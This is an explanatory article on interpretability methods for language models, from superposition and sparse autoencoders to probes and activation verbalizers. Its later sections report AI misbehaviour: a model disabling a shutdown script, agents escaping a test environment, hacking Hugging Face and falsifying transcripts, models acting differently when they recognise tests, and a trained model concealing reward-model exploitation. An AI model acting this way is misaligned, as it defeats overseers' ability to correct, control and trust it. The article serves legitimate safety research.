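$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's vector and adds the products. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. If the first two features are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of those features reads as only 0.5. If all three are present, both activations are zero and the information is lost.

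The trick therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most sentences mention neither the Golden Gate Bridge nor a web request, and hardly any mention both. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two of them interfere much less than in this example. But the trick makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron above responds to all three features, so someone who looked only at that neuron would see no clear pattern.

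Superposition is still a hypothesis, and in 2026 Shone and Dunlap argued for returning to neurons. But the hypothesis gave Anthropic's team a specific problem to solve. In an informal note that Anthropic published in May 2023, Olah described overcoming superposition as the foundation for everything else the team hoped to do, including analyzing very large models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what the features are. They do this with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations $x$ from the language model and converts it into a much longer list $z$, which has one entry for each feature. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

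$$z=\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ is a sum of feature directions, weighted by the entries of $z$. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

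$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and the researcher chooses its strength, $\lambda$.

The penalty matters because a longer list can usually rebuild the same activations in many ways. Suppose an activation vector of length 1 points exactly along a direction for Korean text. The autoencoder can rebuild it from that one feature with an entry of 1, or from two other features whose directions lie 45 degrees to either side, with an entry of about 0.71 for each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a penalty of $\lambda$ and the second about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. If $\lambda$ is too large, though, the autoencoder reduces the penalty by leaving out real detail.

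Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used this method to divide a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. People interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Doing this for millions of features would take far too long, so Anthropic had an AI system write the descriptions. Some of the features represent subtle concepts. Amodei mentions features for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and for musical genres that express discontent.

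The loss does not reward finding features that people can understand or directions that the language model uses. Researchers have to check afterwards whether the features make sense, and they need experiments on the model itself to tell whether it uses the directions.

### Testing causes by activation patching

Activation patching, which van Duijn and colleagues illustrated with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, can also run in the opposite direction. Researchers insert an activation from a different prompt into the run that gives the right answer. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the original activation. The two directions can give different results because another component may compensate for the one the researchers disturbed.

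Arithmetic is convenient to study because the right answer is always known. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) took a model's activation for the number $a$ in the sum $a+b$ and inserted it into a run on another sum, $a'+b$. They measured how much this raised the score the network computes for the answer $a+b$ before the softmax, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They could also insert a formula's approximation of the activation. If the approximation works nearly as well as the original, the formula has captured the information that matters. This is a more demanding test than locating that information.

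Patching each component separately is slow. One of the models studied, GPT-J, has over 400,000 neurons, so the researchers used a faster method, based on gradients, to estimate the effects of individual neurons. Patching also shows little about how the important components affect one another, which a full explanation must include.

### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented a way to map the connections between features on one prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output token.

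1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, but this network, a cross-layer transcoder, predicts what the feed-forward layers will add to the residual stream. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted output of layer $l$ is $\hat{y}^{l}=\sum_{k\le l}W^{k\to l}a^{k}$. As before, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.
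2. They choose a prompt and add error terms, which make up the difference between the predicted and the real outputs. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed, along with the factors that rescale the vectors. The adjusted replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.
3. They calculate the links. With attention fixed, a feature's input is simply a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt's tokens. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the weight of the connection.
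4. They remove the parts that hardly affect the output and group the rest by hand. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes typically loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or amplify a group of features, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

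The last step is essential because the error terms guarantee the right output even if the replacement works quite differently from the model. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the result may understate the match on easy text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest replacement had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

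Ameisen and colleagues also compared the strength of influence between pairs of features in the graphs with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model, and found a correlation of 0.72. The replacement model and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew a lot over later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but much less reliable for predicting long chains of causes.

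### What the graphs revealed in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the paper's introductory example, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" was also connected directly to "Austin".

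To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

In a second case, about rhyme, Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. Evidently, a model that predicts one token at a time can sometimes prepare for a word several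 tokens ahead. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

These examples come from the prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight, which Lindsey and colleagues estimate were about a quarter of those they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their examples existence proofs, which is fair because the experiments establish that Claude used a certain mechanism on a certain prompt, but not how often it does so.

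Some of the researchers' interventions also provide stronger evidence than others. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer will always match the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain how an induction head, the kind that completes "Mr D" with "urs", found the right word. In 2021, researchers had already explained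 how induction heads do this in two-layer models, so here the newer method explains less than the older one.

Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation worked through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs. The gap is therefore not inherent in the approach, although the original case studies still have it.

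Error terms can hide a computation as well. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

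A full account of a language model would have to cover all prompts, not one at a time. In principle, researchers could derive a general wiring diagram from the fixed weights between features. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many have strong weights between them even though they are never active together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these misleading connections as a central obstacle to a general account, and say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying single prompts.

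Other researchers can at least check the method themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for models with open weights, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that several groups have since built their own versions. But if the method found nothing wrong with a model, Lindsey and colleagues would take this as only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem.

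### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition allows a more thorough check than poetry because Ameisen and colleagues could run Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record which sums activated each feature. For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A second path, with moderate precision, also contributes to the size. A third path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

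The feature for 6 and 9 is like an entry in a memorised addition table. Something like it is necessary because a feature can only add up its inputs and become active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every pair of digits that makes 5. It would need a positive total for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if $T(a,b)$ is the total for the digits $a$ and $b$, then

$$T(1,4)+T(2,3)=T(1,3)+T(2,4)$$

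because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the table entries provide it.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the ending 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. The estimate of the answer's size stayed mostly intact, which supports the claim that the paths are separate. But when they suppressed the features for the ending 9, Claude answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 would give a sum ending in 2. So their account is better at predicting which part of the answer will change than at predicting the new digit.

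Lindsey and colleagues found that the same table entry is also active in text that isn't an ordinary sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 dates from 36 + 1959 = 1995. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A memorised list of sums would not explain this, since Claude applied the same component to a problem that doesn't mention addition.

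After Claude gave the one-word answer 95, the researchers asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, and the paths the researchers traced have no step for carrying. The graph is incomplete, so it cannot rule out such a step elsewhere, but the estimate of the sum's size already accounts for the 9 in 95 without one.

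Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that made right answers more likely. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the method, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean Claude was trying to mislead anyone.

### Waves or rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark explain arithmetic in language models differently. They found that three models, each with six to eight billion weights, represent a number as positions on several circles, much as the small network of Nanda and colleagues does. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and another component grows linearly with the number. Together, the circles and the line form a kind of helix.

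With a period of 10, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of every number ending in 5. With a period of 100, each step is 3.6° and the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. If the positions are slightly noisy, the period-100 circle is good for the rough size of the sum and the period-10 circle for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found something close to this in Claude, and they describe their features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the method.

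To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted it into GPT-J in place of the real activations for a number. The real activations raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. The helix, which uses only nine basic functions of the number, raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses for addition. It did considerably worse for multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably uses some other structure there.

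The evidence is weaker for how the model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The researchers located this step in a few feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-J. They suspect it relies on trigonometric identities like those in the small network, but they could not isolate the computation.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of problem one neuron at a time. They concluded that the four models they analysed, including Llama3-8B, use no single algorithm but a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. In the subtraction 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other simple patterns, such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many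 neurons each raise its score slightly.

The researchers identified the components that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced all the others with their average activations, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance on their measure. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough, and the researchers could assign 91 per cent of these to a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. It fell less on other sums, as they had expected.

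The 91 per cent figure warrants some caution because the researchers defined the rules themselves after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60 per cent. They acknowledge that human preconceptions may have influenced the categories.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. If a neuron is active whenever the answer ends in 5, its activity can be described both as a rule of thumb and as a wave with a period of 10. Ameisen and colleagues confirm many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, but add that the rules build on one another in a definite order, which they call a "graph of heuristics". They also found features for answers that begin with a certain digit, which waves do not describe well. The trigonometric account seems to describe well how these models represent numbers, while the heuristic account seems to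 better describe what individual neurons do with them.

### How far the small network's algorithm carries over

The similarity to grokked networks is only partial. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with simple formulas and hardly raise the loss. Kantamneni and Tegmark used formulas to replace the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons for addition, about one per cent of the total. The model then performed roughly 75 per cent as well as it did with the real values. That is impressive for a general language model, but it leaves much more unexplained than in the grokked network, even though addition is one of the simplest tasks such a model can do.

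The course of training also differs. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and found that its rules of thumb accumulated gradually. They found no earlier mechanism that a better one later replaced. Nothing in those copies resembles the long period of memorising that precedes grokking.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 into February. Someone familiar with grokking would have expected it to use the small network's algorithm and rotate around a circle, because language models do arrange the months in one.

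They demonstrated this by patching activations between the two kinds of problem. When they moved the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14. Moving activations from 6 + 8 into the August question made it answer "February". The computation used circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12, which suits decimal numbers. The researchers traced it to 28 neurons in one layer, which the model used for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

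The result is encouraging for reverse engineering, because a few parts of the model account for much of its behavior and the interventions had the predicted effects. It also shows the risk of guessing a large model's algorithm from a small one's. The circle of months exists in the activations, but a researcher who stopped at that finding would have given a neat but wrong explanation. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanisms of arithmetic as still under debate and proposes another account, in which the model handles carrying as a continuous quantity that it rounds, with some noise, to a digit.

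Ameisen and colleagues report that, in their work on addition, they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features only by reading examples of text, as they must for most topics. For instance, they took the table entry for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistakes because they could check every possible sum. Nobody can list every request that a model ought to refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal would be much harder to catch.

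### Whether a full account is worth pursuing

Some researchers, including Google DeepMind's team in late 2025, have turned from full reverse engineering to more immediate uses of interpretability. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the larger goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as one approach to that goal, and says it gives up some rigour to work on the largest models. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program with occasional printed messages, which each reveal only a little, whereas a debugger lets the programmer inspect everything and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future models, which may be very different from today's.

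Gao's evidence of progress comes from much smaller models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the feed-forward layers unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits. Gao hopes to extend the approach to a model like GPT-1, from 2018, and then to larger ones.

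One reader of the essay objected that a full understanding is out of reach in principle, because a language model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question would not help, the reader argued, because a convincing answer must also rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would overturn it. The reader also questioned why the project should be called ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only quite reliable.

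The objection is strong against a complete account that one person could grasp, but weaker against Olah's plan to expand understanding step by step, which can produce useful knowledge even if the account is never complete. Another reader suggested judging the research by what ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, could achieve. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit is large enough to justify trying.

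## The view that partial tools are enough

Neel Nanda was the first author of the 2023 paper that recovered the algorithm for modular addition. Nanda now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and no longer expects anyone to explain a large language model that thoroughly. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda attributes this to "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of them to give robust guarantees about a model.

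Nanda still looks inside models. People who share this view pick a particular safety problem, such as whether a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, and use whatever evidence helps solve it. They accept that most of the model will stay unexplained.

### Why two laboratories changed course

DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had found progress on full reverse engineering disappointing, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away. Models also compensate when parts of them are switched off, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Agents are even harder to reverse engineer because their behaviour depends on many randomly chosen tokens, tool results and turns of conversation.

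Models had also become more interesting to study because some now recognised safety tests or cheated on tasks. Researchers could investigate these problems directly instead of guessing what future models might do. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AI reaches human level within two to five years. It concedes that someone confident that human-level AI is much further away would feel less urgency.

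The team now measures its progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that should track progress on a problem with future ones. For example, one group trains a model to have a secret goal and another group tries to discover it. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only detects statements like "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of them but miss a model that lies without writing such an admission.

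Nanda, Engels and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of some maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they didn't investigate further.

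Anthropic's team described its own change a year later. Lindsey puts more stress on the demand for new methods, whereas DeepMind's team had stressed disappointment with the old ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it is harder to monitor by reading what it writes. Lindsey cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend from the British government's tests. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

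Investigators have often had to work without information about a model's internals. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts. The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. METR's report does not mention activations, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. Evidence from its internals would have been useful because the agents had tampered with the transcripts.

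### Probes and steering vectors

The cheapest internal tool is a linear probe. To build one, researchers record activations on two sets of texts, such as honest answers and lies, and fit a weight for each number in the activation. The probe flags a new activation $h$ if the weighted sum passes a threshold:

$$w\cdot h+b=\sum_i w_i h_i+b>0$$

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the fitted weights are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, with $b=-0.5$. The total is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the probe flags the activation. Lowering $b$ would result in fewer false alarms but more missed lies.

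Steering changes an activation instead of reading it. Researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

One way to get $v$ is to run the model on two prompts that differ only in the concept of interest and subtract one activation from the other. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

These formulas imply that steering can change a probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour. After steering, the probe's total is $w\cdot h+b+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$. In the example, subtracting the vector (1, 0, 0) lowers the total from 0.3 to −0.3, so the probe no longer fires. Researchers therefore have to check what the model does after steering, because the drop may come only from the term that steering adds to the total.

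Probes and steering vectors are crude compared with sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind's team worked on for much of 2024. In the first half of that year, the team tried to reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little from this. A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

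The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, the autoencoders performed worse than probes and steering.

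Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. In a project on made-up answers, two researchers the team supervised unexpectedly found features that indicated whether a model knew any facts about a given person or thing. Amplifying these features could make the model invent facts where it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. The team later put less effort into sparse autoencoders, although it still considered them useful for discovery. Gao and other defenders of full reverse engineering could fairly reply that losing to a probe at detecting a known concept is weak evidence about whether autoencoders can help explain a whole model.

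### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The best-known success of the pragmatic approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company tested it on 100 scenarios that might lead it to take harmful actions. According to Henry's summary of the company's report, the model never took the harmful action, but in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios its output mentioned that it might be in a test. The perfect score might therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

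Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by taking the difference in activations between a sentence that announced a fictional scenario and one that announced a real scenario. When they steered the model away from such directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some of them it began to misbehave. The rate of harmful actions rose to 8 or 9 per cent at most, and stayed between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the misbehaviour was probably not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

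Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe the model as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Anthropic's milder interpretation was that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Anthropic also pointed out that even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time. The experiment does not distinguish between these interpretations, because under either one the model would misbehave more when its suspicion was weaker. But it does show, without a circuit diagram, that the score of zero depended partly on the model's recognising the test.

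The experiment also shows that the method takes a lot of trial and error. According to the DeepMind post, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests altogether but did not bring back blackmail, one of the harmful actions. Someone who tried only those vectors might have concluded that awareness of the test made no difference. Sparse autoencoders did no better than plain steering here, despite years of work on them.

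### Turning activations into text

Researchers who use a probe or a steering vector have to decide in advance which concept to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that doesn't require this. It uses two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of one of the words in its prompt. It writes a description $z$ of less than 500 tokens.
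2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector $R(z)$, its estimate of the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a good estimate, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates.

Together they minimise the average squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the descriptions preserve:

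$$1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description that lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation must contain much of the activation's information. But people might not be able to read that information, since the two copies could develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries written by another Claude model. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled even as the score rose. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

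During testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which the user's message had been translated into English but the answer had not. They later found such examples in the training data. This is a good result by the pragmatic standard, because the descriptions helped lead to a cause that engineers could remove.

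In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool of the sort that agents use. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph of the same run supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers therefore think it noticed the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive.

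They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the model's output. For this they returned to the couplet about the rabbit, now with Opus 4.6. They took the description at the end of the first line, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two resulting vectors, they steered the model by

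$$h'=h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

which makes the size of the change proportional to the size of the activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the steering worked only about half of the time, and some of the lines were odd.

This could just mean that adding a vector for "mouse" makes the model say "mouse". Another experiment largely avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but noted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit changed what the model seemed to believe about the reward without specifying the word it should say. But the effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could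 not reproduce the effect through the public version of the model.

### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.5 had often said that it suspected a test. A model could also suspect one without saying so, and people reading its answers wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. If any description referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. An AI system graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

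Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the model was counted as aware that it was being tested. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16 per cent of transcripts, although the model never mentioned a test. It was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and some descriptions named the benchmark. For real conversations on Claude's website, it was under 1 per cent. Of 50 coding sessions inside Anthropic, two were counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

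These comparison sets matter because the counting rule magnifies small errors. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of a thousand, $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 5 per cent, of the transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. The rule also means that 26 per cent is not an estimate of how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test, and the researchers recommend using such figures only for comparisons.

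They checked the measure in two further ways. First, they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a chatty message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although some of the differences were too small to mean much. Second, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measure moved as expected. I find the steering check less convincing, because adding a vector for "this is a test" may give the verbalizer something to describe regardless of what the model believes.

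On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention that suspicion. So a transcript with no sign of awareness could still come from a model that knew it was in a test.

### Audits of a deliberately misaligned model

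To test whether internal tools help uncover a problem, researchers need a model whose problem they already know. Marks and colleagues made one in 2025 from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which described 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found, for instance, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Noticing the chocolate reveals only a symptom, and to succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them.

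In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues had AI agents conduct the audit. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fictitious study, but failed with one trained on other text. The tool may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data for incriminating passages. Such a search would help little if the data were missing or contained no obvious source of the problem.

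Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder trained only on general text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent when it used other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the response and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

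The improvement is real but leaves the auditor failing at least 85 per cent of the time, on a model that certainly has something to hide. Three details also make the result less general than it sounds:

- The researchers changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They did this because they thought the old rules undervalued it, but the change favours auditors with the new tool. They fixed the rules before scoring all the runs.
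- The choice of layer mattered. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
- When the auditor could search the first-stage training documents, it often found the fictitious study almost at once, and the autoencoder was no help. Nor did it help the auditor find many more of the model's odd habits. Its main contribution was to connect them to a common cause.

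### Descriptions that may be invented

Critics of natural language autoencoders worry most about their fluency. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Its early training adds to this concern, because it learned from summaries that were another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at that point in a text.

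The verbalizer sometimes invents things. One description of the rabbit couplet quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. The researchers compared descriptions with the original texts and found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training may not solve the problem.

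This comparison is possible only for claims about the text. A description's claim that the model is planning to mislead a grader cannot be checked this way, and rules of thumb learned on easy claims may not carry over to it. Anthropic therefore tries to confirm important findings by other methods before it fully trusts them, as it did with the attribution graph for the rigged tool. This makes the descriptions useful as a source of hypotheses, but it does not help much with a finding that no other method can check.

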